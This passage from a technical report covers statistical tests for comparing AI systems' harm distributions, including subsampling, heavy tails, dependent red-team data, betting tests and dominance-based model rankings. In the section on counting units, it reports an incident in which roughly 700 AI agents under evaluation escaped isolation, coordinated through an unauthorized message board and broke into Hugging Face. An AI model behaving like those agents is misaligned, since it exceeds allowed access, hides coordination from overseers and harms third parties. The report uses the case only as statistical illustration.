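The resulting errors usually understate the harm. A sample that happens to lack extreme harms has a low mean and a small spread, so its confidence interval is too low and too narrow.

### Smaller resamples

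One fix is to resample fewer than n observations. The "m out of n" bootstrap draws m outcomes with replacement, and subsampling draws them without replacement. A subsample of 20 harms from 1,000 is itself a sample of size 20 from the population, so its extremes vary much as they would in new data. Both methods work in large samples if m grows without limit while m/n shrinks to zero.

Romano and Wolf (1999), in *Subsampling inference for the mean in the heavy-tailed case*, applied subsampling to the t-statistic, which is the error of the sample mean divided by its estimated standard error. Subsampling the mean itself requires knowing or estimating the tail index α, because the error shrinks at the rate n^(1/α − 1). The t-statistic removes this requirement because an extreme harm inflates both its numerator and its denominator. The theory covers 1 < α ≤ 2 and assumes independent observations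 and a tail regular enough for sums to approach a stable law.

To choose m, Romano and Wolf calculated a confidence interval for each of many values and picked a value where the endpoints changed least. They then simulated 1,000 samples of 100 Pareto observations for each tail index and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true mean. The table compares the normal approximation, which wrongly assumes a finite variance, with symmetric intervals from the subsampled t-statistic.

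| Tail index | Normal approximation | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 92% |
| 1.7 | 75% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 88% |
| 1.3 | 52% | 82% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 61% |

Subsampling is much better, but at a tail index of 1.1 its interval still misses the true mean in almost 40% of samples. For symmetric stable distributions, the normal approximation covered the mean at least 92% of the time. The Pareto results are a better guide for harms, because harms cannot be negative and so are skewed whenever their tail is heavy.

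Cornea and Davidson are less optimistic about smaller resamples. For a symmetric stable distribution with index 1.5, they report that no resample size m worked well unless the sample was as large as 2,000. Romano and Wolf found 96% coverage in the same case with only 100 observations, but they used symmetric intervals, in which errors on the two sides can offset each other. Their equal-tailed intervals, which are closer to the one-sided tests that Cornea and Davidson ran, covered the mean only 79% of the time. Dominance tests are also one-sided, so Cornea and Davidson's result is probably the relevant one.

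Subsampling methods are also less precise. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) point out in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that these methods give much wider confidence sets than the ordinary bootstrap. Some of that extra width is warranted, because the ordinary bootstrap's intervals are too narrow in this setting.

### Modelling the tail

Another repair is to assume a shape for the tail and estimate it. Cornea and Davidson estimate the tail index and the skewness from the largest and smallest observations, draw new samples from a stable distribution with those values, and compare the observed t-statistic with the simulated ones. They tested this method on samples of 100 to 1,000 observations, with 10,000 replications of each case. It performed very well on samples as small as 100 when the data were symmetric and the tail index was 1.5. But when the index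 was 1.1 and the data were completely skewed, the error in a test's rejection probability could reach 0.7 even with 1,000 observations. Harm distributions that are one-sided and have a very heavy tail fall into this second case.

The estimated tail index can depend heavily on how many losses are used. Hill's estimator, which Cornea and Davidson use, divides each of the k − 1 largest losses by the k-th largest, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and inverts the average. Suppose the five largest losses are 200, 100, 50, 40 and 25. With k = 5, the average logarithm is 1.157, so the estimated index is 0.86, which implies an infinite mean. With k = 4, the estimate is 1.09, which implies a finite mean. Romano and Wolf say that choosing k is very difficult and that the choice can have tremendous effects even in samples of more than a thousand.

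Extreme-value models extrapolate beyond the data. The analyst fits a Pareto-type curve to the harms above some high level and uses it to calculate the stop-loss transform at thresholds that few or no observations reach. This accounts for unseen events, assuming the same curve continues past the largest recorded harm.

Suppose 40 of 4,000 uses cause harm above 10 units, and the estimated tail index is 1.5. The fitted transform at t = 1,000 is then 0.02. If the tail is exactly Pareto, the standard error of the index is about 1.5/√40, or 0.24, and its 95% range is roughly 1.03 to 1.97. Over that range, the transform at 1,000 runs from about 0.001 to almost 3. Reporting only the central estimate omits this uncertainty, and the range itself excludes any uncertainty about whether the tail is Pareto.

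### Capping the harms

The simplest fix is to count every harm above a cap c as c. All moments are then finite, so the conditions for both stop-loss tests hold. At a threshold t below c, the stop-loss transform of the capped harm equals the original transform at t minus the original transform at c. This difference is the area under the exceedance curve between t and c.

Dropping the area beyond c can change the ranking. In the example with mean harms of 1.67 and 0.003, the exceedance curves cross at 1,000. With a cap of 1,000 or less, the heavier-tailed system is no more harmful at any threshold, which is easy to confirm from the data. Without the cap, the stop-loss order ranks neither system as less harmful. A conclusion about capped harms, like one about a restricted range of thresholds, does not apply to losses beyond the limit.

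A high cap may also meet the theory's requirements without helping in practice. Capping the Pareto harm with index 1.5 at 10,000 makes its variance finite, but 93% of its average squared harm comes from the one use in 1,000 that causes more than 100 units. A sample of 1,000 is no more reliable than before because it contains about one such use. The large-sample theory becomes relevant only when the sample includes many harms near the cap.

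### When the mean is infinite

The tail index found for nuclear losses is about 0.7, and any index of 1 or less implies an infinite mean if the pattern continues without limit. Real harm is finite, since there is only so much money to lose and there are only so many people to injure. In *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, Côté and Wang accept that the world's money is finite but maintain that infinite-mean models are relevant to catastrophic and operational risks. Unless the recorded harms come close to the limit, their average is about as unstable as it would be with no limit.

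First-order dominance still works in this setting, because exceedance probabilities are always finite. The stop-loss order cannot distinguish between two infinite-mean harms, because their stop-loss transforms are infinite at every threshold and each system trivially counts as no more harmful than the other.

Côté and Wang found that standard textbooks use two definitions of the convex order. Both say that X is below Y if E[v(X)] ≤ E[v(Y)] for every convex function v that they include. The broad definition includes every convex v for which both expectations are well defined, even if infinite, while the narrow one requires both to be finite. The definitions are equivalent when the means of X and Y are finite, but not otherwise.

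Even the broad definition gives odd results for the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist. Let X have a standard Cauchy distribution and let Y = 2X, so that Y is more spread out. For any non-constant convex v, the expectations of v(X) and v(Y) are both infinite whenever they are defined, so the required inequality holds in both directions. X is therefore below Y and Y is also below X, although their distributions differ.

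The narrow definition also gives a relation that is not transitive, so an analyst cannot use it to build a ranking. If X has a Cauchy distribution, the only convex functions with finite expectations under it are constant. The definition therefore ranks a guaranteed loss of 1 below X, and X below a guaranteed loss of 1,000. But it doesn't rank the loss of 1 below the loss of 1,000, because their means differ.

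The Cauchy distribution allows negative values, which harms do not have, so another of Côté and Wang's results is more worrying for harms. If Y's positive part has an infinite mean, X is below Y in the convex order exactly when E[v(X)] is no greater than E[v(Y)] for every *decreasing* convex v. Doubling every harm lowers the value of any decreasing function. So if X is a Pareto harm with index 0.7, which has an infinite mean, then 2X is below X in the convex order, and an analyst who reads "below" as "safer" would choose the system that does twice the harm.

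### When spreading the risk increases it

Suppose a company can give all its work to one AI system or divide it equally between two independent ones, and each system's harm is proportional to its share of the work. The total harm is then either X₁ or the average (X₁ + X₂)/2. If the mean is finite, the average is less spread out in the convex order, which is the usual argument for diversification.

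Spreading risk can make the outcome worse when harms have infinite mean. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022), Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved that a weighted average of independent Pareto harms with infinite mean is at least as likely as a single harm to exceed any threshold, so the average is worse by first-order dominance. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) notes that in 2002 Embrechts and co-authors had proved the result for two Pareto harms with index 1/2.

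In that case, a single harm exceeds x with probability 1/√x, and the average of two independent harms exceeds x with probability √(2x − 1)/x. The ratio of the second to the first is √(2 − 1/x), which is 1 at the minimum harm and rises towards √2 as x grows. At x = 100, the probability is 10% with one system and 14.1% with two.

This happens because a single very large harm usually accounts for most of the total. An average of k harms exceeds a large x mainly when one of them exceeds kx. The probability of that is about k × (kx)^−α = k^(1−α) × x^−α. Spreading the work over ten systems therefore roughly doubles the probability of exceeding x when the tail index α is 0.7, but cuts it by about two thirds when α is 1.5.

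The conclusion depends on how harm scales with a system's share of the work. If halving that share halves how often the system fails but not how much damage each failure does, two identical systems are no worse than one. The conclusion also depends on whether total harm has a limit. If no harm can exceed L, the average of two harms is close to L only when both are, so spreading the risk makes outcomes near the limit rarer.

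The theorems cover only certain families of distributions, and an analyst with real data does not know whether they apply. *Nonparametric tests for stochastic dominance between linear combinations of risks* (Lando and Oliveira, 2026) presents a test for this situation. It uses one sample of independent harms. The null hypothesis is that one weighted combination, such as the average of two harms, first-order dominates (is stochastically larger than) another, such as a single harm. The test does not compare two systems or test for the stop-loss order.

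The procedure estimates the distribution of an average of two harms by averaging every pair of observations. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two estimated curves in the direction that contradicts the null hypothesis. Lando and Oliveira offer two ways to find the critical value. One is a bootstrap that subtracts the original gap from each resampled gap. The other simulates Cauchy data, which lie on the borderline of the null hypothesis because an average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them.

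The simulations used samples of 100 and 500 observations, with 1,000 replications and tests at the 10% level. They compared the average of two Pareto harms with a single one. At an index of 1, where the null hypothesis is true, the bootstrap version of the test never rejected it at either sample size. With 500 observations and a finite mean, it rejected the false null hypothesis in 10.4% of samples at an index of 2, 35.8% at 3 and 70.9% at 5. The Cauchy version takes seconds instead of about 15 minutes but has less power, rejecting in 24.7% of samples at an index of 5. The bootstrap version's rejection rate at an index of 2 is close to the test's 10% level, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that spreading the risk increases it.

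Lando and Oliveira also applied the test to 26,444 French motor liability claims and 22,721 fire claims. For motor claims, it firmly rejected the hypothesis that averaging two or five claims gives a stochastically larger loss, but did not reject it for averages of 10 to 200. For fire claims, it did not reject the hypothesis for averages of up to 20, and the results for 50 and 100 were borderline. They read the motor results as a sign that pooling many claims may make the average loss stochastically larger. This reading calls for caution because any finite sample has a finite mean, which averaging does not change, so the estimated curves have to cross somewhere. The test shows only whether the crossing is larger than chance would explain.

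### Ratings with a top level

Many red-team datasets have no heavy tails, because their severity scores stop at a fixed maximum. On a scale from 0 to 5, every event too severe for level 4 gets a 5, which statisticians call top-coding. The k-th moment of a score on this scale cannot exceed 5^k, so every moment is finite and the conditions for both stop-loss tests hold.

The tests are then valid for the ratings but give no information about how severe the events at level 5 are. Suppose level 5 starts at 100 units of harm and each of two systems reaches it in 1% of uses. The first system causes exactly 100 units each time, while the second system's harms follow a Pareto tail with index 1.5 from 100 upwards, so they average 300. If the systems are otherwise identical, their ratings have the same distribution, and a test at the 5% level will reject only about 5% of the time, regardless of sample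 size. Yet the second system causes 2 more units of expected harm per use, and the difference would be infinite if the tail index were 1.

A rating scale's top level can also make unseen events look unimportant. After 500 trials with no events rated 5, the rate of such events could still be 0.6%. At that rate, they would add at most 5 × 0.006 = 0.03 to the average score, which most readers would ignore. But if a typical event at that level causes 1,000 units of harm, they would add 6 units of expected harm per use. Evaluators can limit the problem by recording an estimate of the actual damage from each top-level event. Where no estimate exists, they can publish the number of top-level events and show how the comparison changes under several assumed average harms for that level.

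## Dependent observations and adaptive testing

Almost every calculation so far has assumed that the outcomes of different uses are independent. Red-team data rarely fit this assumption. One attack idea produces dozens of similar prompts, a single rater scores hundreds of outputs, and several newspapers report the same accident. This repetition makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Two models usually answer the same prompts, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, which usually makes a comparison between them more precise. The harms that add up to a yearly total may also share a cause, which changes the distribution of the total.

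### What 2,000 outputs are worth

Suppose a tester collects 2,000 outputs from one model, 40 from each of 50 attack families (groups of prompts built on the same idea). Different families are independent, but the severity scores of two outputs from the same family have a correlation ρ of 0.2. If a single score has variance σ², the variance of a family's total score is 40σ² + 40 × 39 × ρσ², and the variance of the overall mean is

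(σ²/2,000) × (1 + 39ρ).

The factor on the right is the design effect, which is 8.8 here. Dividing 2,000 by 8.8 gives an effective sample size of about 227, so we can estimate the mean from these outputs about as precisely as from 227 independent ones. A test that ignores the families underestimates the standard error by a factor of about three. When two such samples have equal true means, a one-sided test that ignores the families will reject at the 5% level about 29% of the time.

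Collecting more outputs from the same families would help little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 50/0.2 = 250. Taking 20 outputs from each of 100 families would raise the effective sample size to 417 without increasing the total number of outputs.

A stop-loss transform has no single effective sample size, because the correlation between outputs can vary with the threshold. Mild harms may turn up in all families, while severe ones come from the few that break the model completely. In the extreme case, either all 40 outputs from a family are severe or none are, so the effective sample size for severe harm is 50, the number of families. If none of the 2,000 outputs is severe, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe harm is then 5.8%, compared with 0.15% for independent outputs.

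Raters cause a similar problem that is easier to miss. Suppose families account for 20% of the variance in scores and differences between raters account for 5%. If ten raters each score an equal share of every family, the variance of the mean is σ² × (0.20/50 + 0.05/10 + 0.75/2,000), and the effective sample size falls to 107. The raters contribute more error than the families because there are only ten of them. With a single rater or judge model, no resampling method can measure this error, because the data contain no second rater's scores to compare.

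### Resampling families and blocks of time

The usual bootstrap draws individual outputs, which breaks up the families. A cluster bootstrap draws 50 families with replacement, keeps all the outputs of each family it draws, and recalculates the gap between the two curves. The critical value then reflects the variation between families.

This works well only with a reasonable number of families. With five families, there are 126 different resamples, and the bootstrap variance averages four fifths of what it should be. If the family averages are roughly normal, a one-sided test of a mean at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis about 11% of the time with five families and 5.5% of the time with 50.

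Unequal family sizes can reduce the effective sample size as much as having few families. Suppose one family supplies 1,020 of the 2,000 outputs and the other 49 supply 20 each. With the same correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size drops from 227 to 19. The large family is also missing from 36% of bootstrap resamples, so the results depend heavily on whether it was drawn. Giving each family equal weight raises the effective sample size to 209, but it also changes the quantity being estimated from the average harm of an output to the average harm of a family. The analyst should choose between these two quantities on their merits.

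Incident data have no obvious families, but harms in neighbouring weeks may be correlated. Suppose an analyst has ten years of weekly totals, and the correlation between totals k weeks apart is 0.5^k. The 520 totals then estimate the mean about as precisely as 173 independent ones would. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive weeks and joins them into a new series. Blocks of four weeks reproduce only 69% of the variance of the mean, because weeks on either side of a join are unrelated. Blocks of 26 weeks reproduce 95%, but the original series contains only 20 non-overlapping blocks of that length.

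*Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, 2005) uses subsampling instead. For the weekly data, the analyst would take each of the 495 overlapping runs of 26 weeks, find the largest gap between the two systems' curves in that run, and multiply it by √26. The test rejects dominance if the largest gap in the full data, multiplied by √520, is above the 95th percentile of these 495 values. Each run is an unaltered stretch of the data, so it preserves the dependence between weeks and between systems. If one system really is worse at some threshold, the gap there is multiplied by 22.8 in the full data but only 5.1 in each run, so with enough data the test will detect it.

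The method assumes that the pattern of dependence stays the same over time, and it needs many blocks. It helps little with five attack families, because there are only ten ways to choose two of them, and ten values are too few to estimate a 95th percentile. Unequal family sizes make the problem worse, because a subsample that includes a very large family behaves differently from one that doesn't.

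### Agents or events?

Analysts must also decide what counts as one observation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

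If each agent is an observation, 58% of the sample took part. With 1,200 independent agents, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points. But these agents were far from independent, because they shared tools and gave each other work. Shivam reports that one agent issued hundreds of assignments. In a sample of 30 agents' records, nine agents had received work that traced back to it. Even with a correlation of only 0.2, 1,200 agents in one cluster would provide as much information about the general rate of such behaviour as five independent agents, and treating the whole event as one observation would reduce the sample size to one.

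The counting unit also changes the severity curve. Suppose the intrusion caused 700 units of harm. Dividing that harm equally among the 700 participants gives 700 harms of one unit each. The agent-level data would be the same if 700 agents had each caused one unit of harm in unrelated incidents. Event-level data would contain one harm of 700 units in the first case and 700 harms of one unit in the second. A regulator worried about disasters would want to distinguish the two cases.

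TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes a security adviser who attributed the incident to roughly 200 impossible evaluation tasks. The task may be a sensible intermediate unit for grouping agents. But agents on different tasks also communicated, so the tasks weren't independent either.

Counting agents is reasonable for estimating what share of them join in once coordination has started. To estimate how often evaluations lead to intrusions, we need to count both the intrusion events and the comparable evaluations in which no intrusion occurred. In either case, reports of the same event should not count as separate observations.

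### Two models given the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, each prompt's difficulty affects both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the difference in means is 40% of its value for independent samples. 500 shared prompts therefore estimate the difference as precisely as 1,250 separate prompts for each model.

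An analyst who resamples the two models' scores separately loses this advantage. The critical value for the difference in means is about 1.6 times too high, so a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 0.5% and loses power. If the correlation is negative, because prompts that elicit harmful responses from one model tend not to elicit them from the other, the critical value is too low. With a correlation of −0.5, the error rate would be about 9%.

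The remedy is to resample prompts and keep both models' scores for each prompt. Beare and Clarke (2022), in *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance*, apply this to a rank-based test of first-order dominance. For each level of harm, they plot the share of one sample at or below that level against the corresponding share of the other sample. The test statistic measures the area where this curve is on the wrong side of the diagonal. Tables of critical values exist for independent samples, but they don't apply to matched pairs, because the correct values depend on how the paired outcomes are related. Beare and Clarke therefore draw one set of random counts for how often each pair appears in the resample, and use it for both samples.

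They also estimate the contact set, which makes the test less conservative. In their simulations, this could improve power considerably while controlling errors for reasonable settings, and the results were particularly encouraging when the pairs were strongly dependent.

Their test is a poor fit for most red-team data, however. The theory excludes scores with only a few levels. With enough data, the test would also reject a true hypothesis if half of each system's uses caused no harm, because the plotted curve would start at a height of 0.5, well above the diagonal, even for identical systems. For such data, resampling prompts in the same way but measuring the gap between the exceedance curves directly is safer. If the prompts come in families, the analyst should resample whole families, along with both models' scores.

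### When harms share a cause

Dependence between harms affects the distribution of the total even if we know each harm's distribution exactly. If two uses of system B each cause 50 units of harm with probability 0.02, the expected total is 2 however the uses are related.

| Relation between the two uses | Chance of a total of 50 | Chance of a total of 100 | Average in the worst 2% | Expected excess over 50 |
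|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fail together | 0.04 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.0392 | 0.0004 | 51 | 0.02 |
| Always fail together | 0 | 0.02 | 100 | 1 |

In the last row, the two harms are always at the same quantile of their respective distributions. Among all ways of combining harms with fixed individual distributions, this gives the largest total in the convex order.

Expected shortfall at p is the average harm over the worst share p of cases. Within the worst share p of cases for the total X + Y, the average of X is at most X's own expected shortfall at p, and the same is true of Y. The total's expected shortfall is therefore at most the sum of the two separate ones. Perfectly aligned harms reach this limit at every p, because the worst cases for X are also the worst cases for Y. Since the mean of the total is the same for every kind of dependence, the aligned total is the upper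 bound in the convex order.

An analyst who knows nothing about how the harms depend on each other can safely use the sum of their separate expected shortfalls, which is never less than the expected shortfall of the total. This upper bound holds for any number of harms. With three or more, there may be no matching lower bound, because three harms cannot always be arranged so that each pair moves in opposite directions.

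*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* proves that the upper bound holds even without finite means. Its example uses two gains with a tail index of 0.8. In the worst quarter of cases, the average total gain is 3.2 if the gains move in opposite directions, 1.0 if they are independent and 0.4 if they move together. For harms with infinite mean, however, the convex order does not reliably identify the worse total, as the Pareto examples showed.

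Failures that happen together can also undo a ranking that holds for single uses. A single use of A is below a single use of B in the convex order, but if ten uses of A always fail together, they cause 100 units of harm with probability 0.10, so the expected excess over 50 units is 5. For ten independent uses of B, the expected excess is 0.85. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model therefore needs to know whether the copies fail together, and testing each copy alone will not reveal this.

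The bound also takes the individual distributions as given, but interaction can change them. At Hugging Face, agents acted on discoveries and assignments from other agents. A bound calculated from tests of isolated agents would not cover harm that an agent causes only because other agents helped it.

### Stopping after a success

Red-teamers often stop when an attack works, or use what they have learned to design the next one. Both habits make sense for finding faults, but they distort ordinary estimates. Suppose each tester tries system B until the first harmful response, then estimates the rate of harmful responses as one divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate is 2%, these estimates average about 8%, because lucky early successes produce very high estimates. Dividing total successes by total attempts across many testers largely removes this bias.

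A bootstrap test at the 5% level limits the error rate for a single test at a sample size fixed in advance. If the analyst instead tests after every new batch and stops at the first rejection, each test adds another chance of a false rejection, and the overall error rate rises above 5%.

*Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) develops anytime-valid tests of stochastic dominance, which remain valid however often the analyst checks the data and whenever the analyst stops. The null hypothesis here is that Y is no more harmful than X under first-order dominance, and the data arrive in pairs, one outcome from each system.

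The test works like a gambling game in which the analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and picks a harm threshold. Before seeing each pair, the analyst bets a fraction λ of the money that only Y's harm will exceed the threshold. The money is multiplied by 1 + λ if only Y's harm exceeds it, by 1 − λ if only X's does, and stays the same otherwise.

If the null hypothesis is true, Y is no more likely than X to exceed the threshold, so the game is fair at best and the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would have an expected wealth of more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. The analyst can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20, without correcting for having checked after every pair.

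A single win is weak evidence in this game, because it can at most double the wealth. With λ = 0.5, it takes eight wins and no losses to reach 20. The best λ is (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the probability that only Y exceeds the threshold and q is the probability that only X does. Suppose Y is system B, X is system C, and their failures are independent. The best λ is then about 0.34, and the wealth takes about 1,700 pairs to reach 20. If every prompt that makes C fail also makes B fail, then q is zero and the analyst can bet almost all the wealth each time. The wealth then reaches 20 after five wins, which take about 500 pairs on average.

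Nobody knows p, q or the best threshold in advance. Arnold and colleagues estimate λ from earlier pairs and divide the money among many thresholds, giving more to those where Y has looked worse so far. The bets can depend on past data in any way, as long as the analyst fixes them before the next pair arrives. If Y is more likely to exceed some threshold, then under mild conditions on the weights, the wealth eventually passes any target.

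### What the simulations found

Arnold and colleagues simulated up to 2,000 independent pairs, with 100 repetitions of each case, using distributions whose curves coincide over part or all of the range. The error rate of the betting tests stayed at or below 5% under continuous monitoring. They also monitored three conventional tests in the same way: the bootstrap test of Barrett and Donald, the 2005 subsampling test of Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, and the later contact-set test. The error rates of all three soon exceeded 5% and kept rising.

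Even with this protection, the betting test was the fastest of the four tests in one case where the null hypothesis was false. It rejected after 116.7 pairs on average, compared with 126.0 for the subsampling test, the next fastest. The conventional tests had an advantage in this comparison, because continuous monitoring gave them extra chances to reject. In a similar comparison, the betting tests needed fewer than 120 pairs, while other sequential tests needed between about 390 and 3,800.

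Another simulation showed why the thresholds should adapt. The analyst's initial thresholds lay outside the region where dominance failed. The wealth did not grow when these thresholds stayed fixed, but when the analyst updated them from the data, it grew almost as fast as with thresholds that were well placed from the start. An evaluator who fixes all thresholds among minor harms could similarly miss a difference among severe ones.

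The paper's real data come from baseball, where each batter's result is one of five ordered outcomes, from an out to a home run. The test needs only the order of the outcomes, so it would suit severity ratings equally well. The paper compares batters' results the first and third times they face a pitcher in a game. For one pitcher, Jack Flaherty, the evidence that batters had some advantage the third time reached 107 by the end of the 2020 season but had fallen to 13 by the end of 2025. The 5% guarantee applies if the test rejects when the evidence first reaches 20, but such a large later drop is a reason for caution.

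### Using betting tests on harm data

The basic first-order test assumes that the pairs are independent of one another and come from the same distribution, though the two outcomes within a pair may be related in any way. Red-team data often violate independence between pairs because testers reuse successful ideas.

The same bets remain valid for changing data if the null hypothesis is the stronger claim that, at every step, Y is no more harmful than X given everything so far. A tester can then choose each prompt in light of earlier results, provided both systems receive it. Rejection shows that this claim failed at some step of the test. It does not show that Y is more harmful in ordinary use, and it is unsurprising if the tester mostly looked for Y's weaknesses.

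For clustered outputs, an analyst can use a version that Arnold and colleagues propose for unpaired data, betting on the difference between two batches' averages. Treating each attack family as one batch allows any dependence within families but can greatly reduce power. If Y exceeds a threshold one percentage point more often than X in every family, the wealth after 50 families is at most 1.01^50, or about 1.6. Reaching 20 would take about 300 families.

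Testing the stop-loss order requires an upper bound b on harm. Each bet depends on the excess over a threshold divided by the largest possible excess. Without this scaling, the gambler could lose more than the stake on one enormous harm. The corresponding test for gains needs only a lower bound. Harm's lower bound of zero doesn't help here because the stop-loss order concerns the upper end of the scale.

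Rating scales have a top level, and the number of people injured cannot exceed the population, but financial losses have no obvious bound. Setting the bound b too high makes the test weak. Suppose the analyst tests the false claim that B is no more harmful than A in the stop-loss order, and bets at a threshold of 10. With b = 50, each harmful use of B can double the wealth, so five harmful uses are enough, which takes about 250 uses on average. With b = 1,000, each harmful use raises the wealth by at most 4%, so the test needs 76 of them, which takes about 3,800 uses. If b is too low, the analyst can count larger harms as b, but the test is then valid only for the capped harms. Arnold and colleagues mention that an assumption about the tails can replace the bound in the version for gains. However, the tails must shrink at least as fast as an exponential curve, and those of heavy-tailed harms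 shrink more slowly.

To establish dominance, the analyst again needs a restricted range of thresholds, and also a minimum gap between the curves, because no betting test can gain evidence for every pair of distributions in which one dominates the other. On a severity scale from 0 to 5, the analyst can run a separate game at each of the five thresholds and conclude that X is no more harmful than Y once the wealth in all five games is at least 20. The game at the rarest level will usually take longest. If X reaches level 5 in 1% of uses and Y in 2%, independently, that game needs about 1,700 pairs.

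## Measurements of models that compare whole distributions of harm

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, a team at IBM used a bootstrap to test first- and second-order dominance between language models. Few other studies of models use dominance, though one uses it as a training constraint. Several others measure related quantities, such as changes in severity from prompt to response or the probability of a rare harmful output.

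### Ranking models by dominance

The IBM team first combined several metrics into one score for each output. They arranged each metric so that higher was better, then replaced each value with the share of all the models' outputs that scored no higher on that metric. The combined score is a weighted geometric mean of these shares.

For each pair of models, the team then calculated a violation ratio, which is like the violation share in almost dominance but uses squared gaps. The first-order ratio is the fraction of the total squared gap between the two quantile functions that counts against dominance. The second-order ratio uses the running integrals of the quantile functions instead. With a fixed tolerance, the null hypothesis is that the ratio exceeds the tolerance, so a rejection is evidence of almost dominance.

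A single tolerance may not rank many models consistently, so the team also ranked each model by its average violation ratio against all the others. They estimated the variance of each statistic from 1,000 bootstrap resamples and used a normal approximation for the critical value. To correct for multiple tests, they divided the 5% level by the number of pairs. They combined the results into a single ranking with a Borda count, which orders models by their number of pairwise wins.

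The relative test gives an order even when the curves cross. With only two models, it is the same as almost dominance at a tolerance of 1/2, so the model with the smaller violation ratio ranks higher. Squaring the gaps between the curves can reverse the ranking. Suppose system A causes 10 units of harm with probability 0.10 and system C causes 50 units with probability 0.01. Without squaring, 30.8% of the area between the curves counts against C, so C ranks higher. With squaring, 64% counts against C, so A ranks higher, because C's excess of 40 units in the worst 1% of uses then outweighs A's excess of 10 units in the next 9%.

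Replacing values with pooled shares has a larger effect. The team note that this step preserves the order of each metric's values, which is enough for first-order dominance on a single metric. The second-order comparison also depends on the distances between values, which the pooled shares change. Suppose harm is the only metric and the analyst pools equal numbers of uses of A and B (50 units with probability 0.02). A harmless use then scores 1, a harm of 10 scores 0.06 and a harm of 50 scores 0.01. Because harms of 10 and 50 now score almost the same, B's average score is 0.98 and A's is 0.91. B would almost dominate A in the second-order test, although A is below B in the convex order of the original harms.

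In the toxicity experiment, five models completed 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts ten times each, for 200,000 completions per model. Perspective API, an automated service that rates text, scored the completions on six metrics, including insult, threat and profanity. In the table, 1 is the least toxic.

| Text scored | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
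| Completion only | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt and completion | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The first- and second-order tests gave the same rankings here. Within the Llama family, the larger models were more toxic. Falcon moved from fourth to second when the scorer's input also included the prompt. The result is a list of ranks, so readers can't tell from it whether the best model's curve was below the others throughout or crossed them.

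The tests' rankings differed more from those based on mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure. Like a rank test, the win rate counts how often a model beats its rivals, but not by how much it wins or loses. In a separate comparison of 12 models following instructions, Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last on the dominance tests, because it had the heaviest tail of bad outputs.

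The basic IBM score normalizes each metric separately and does not account for correlations between them. The team tried an alternative that does, but it took 1.5 hours for 5,000 samples, compared with less than a second for the basic score, and gave less stable rankings in small samples. A later paper, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), compares the metrics jointly instead of combining them into one score. It uses a multivariate form of the pairing that defines first-order dominance, and proves that the bootstrap is consistent for its statistic. This removes the need to choose weights but makes two models harder to rank, because a model has to do at least as well on every metric at once.

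*SHARP* (2026) makes a related case about social harms, arguing that average scores hide how harm is distributed.

### Dominance as a training constraint

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learned from people's preferences scores the responses. Safe RLHF, a variant, adds a separate cost model for harmfulness and requires the average cost to stay below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

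Their condition compares the model in training with a reference model. Let Q(q) be the cost at quantile q. The total improvement is

∫ (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))+ dq,

and training must bring it to at least κ, which they set to 10. Quantiles where the new model costs more count as zero.

This does not enforce first-order dominance, as a case with two quantiles shows. Suppose the reference model's cost is 20 for half of its responses and 30 for the other half, and training changes these costs to 0 and 60. The lower half improves by 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the condition holds. But the upper half worsens by 0.5 × 30 = 15, and the mean cost rises from 25 to 30.

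Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure "does not by itself certify" dominance. They prove that the mean cost falls by at least κ minus the total worsening, which here is 10 − 15 = −5. They say the worsening typically approaches zero as training converges, but to require dominance they would have to limit the worsening itself to zero.

They also weight the quantiles, which connects the condition to spectral risk measures. If all the weight is on the worst 10% of responses, for example, the condition depends only on those responses, so the new model can become worse on all the others without violating it.

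They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with each of seven weightings and compared the results with the same model trained by Safe RLHF. The prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The cost model classed 93% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe, compared with 55% before either kind of training. In the table, a positive gain means a lower cost than under Safe RLHF, and ± gives the standard deviation over the three runs. The last column uses HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o mini judged which of two responses there was less harmful.

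| Weighting | Safe responses | Gain in mean cost | Gain in weighted cost | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Around the 90% quantile | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
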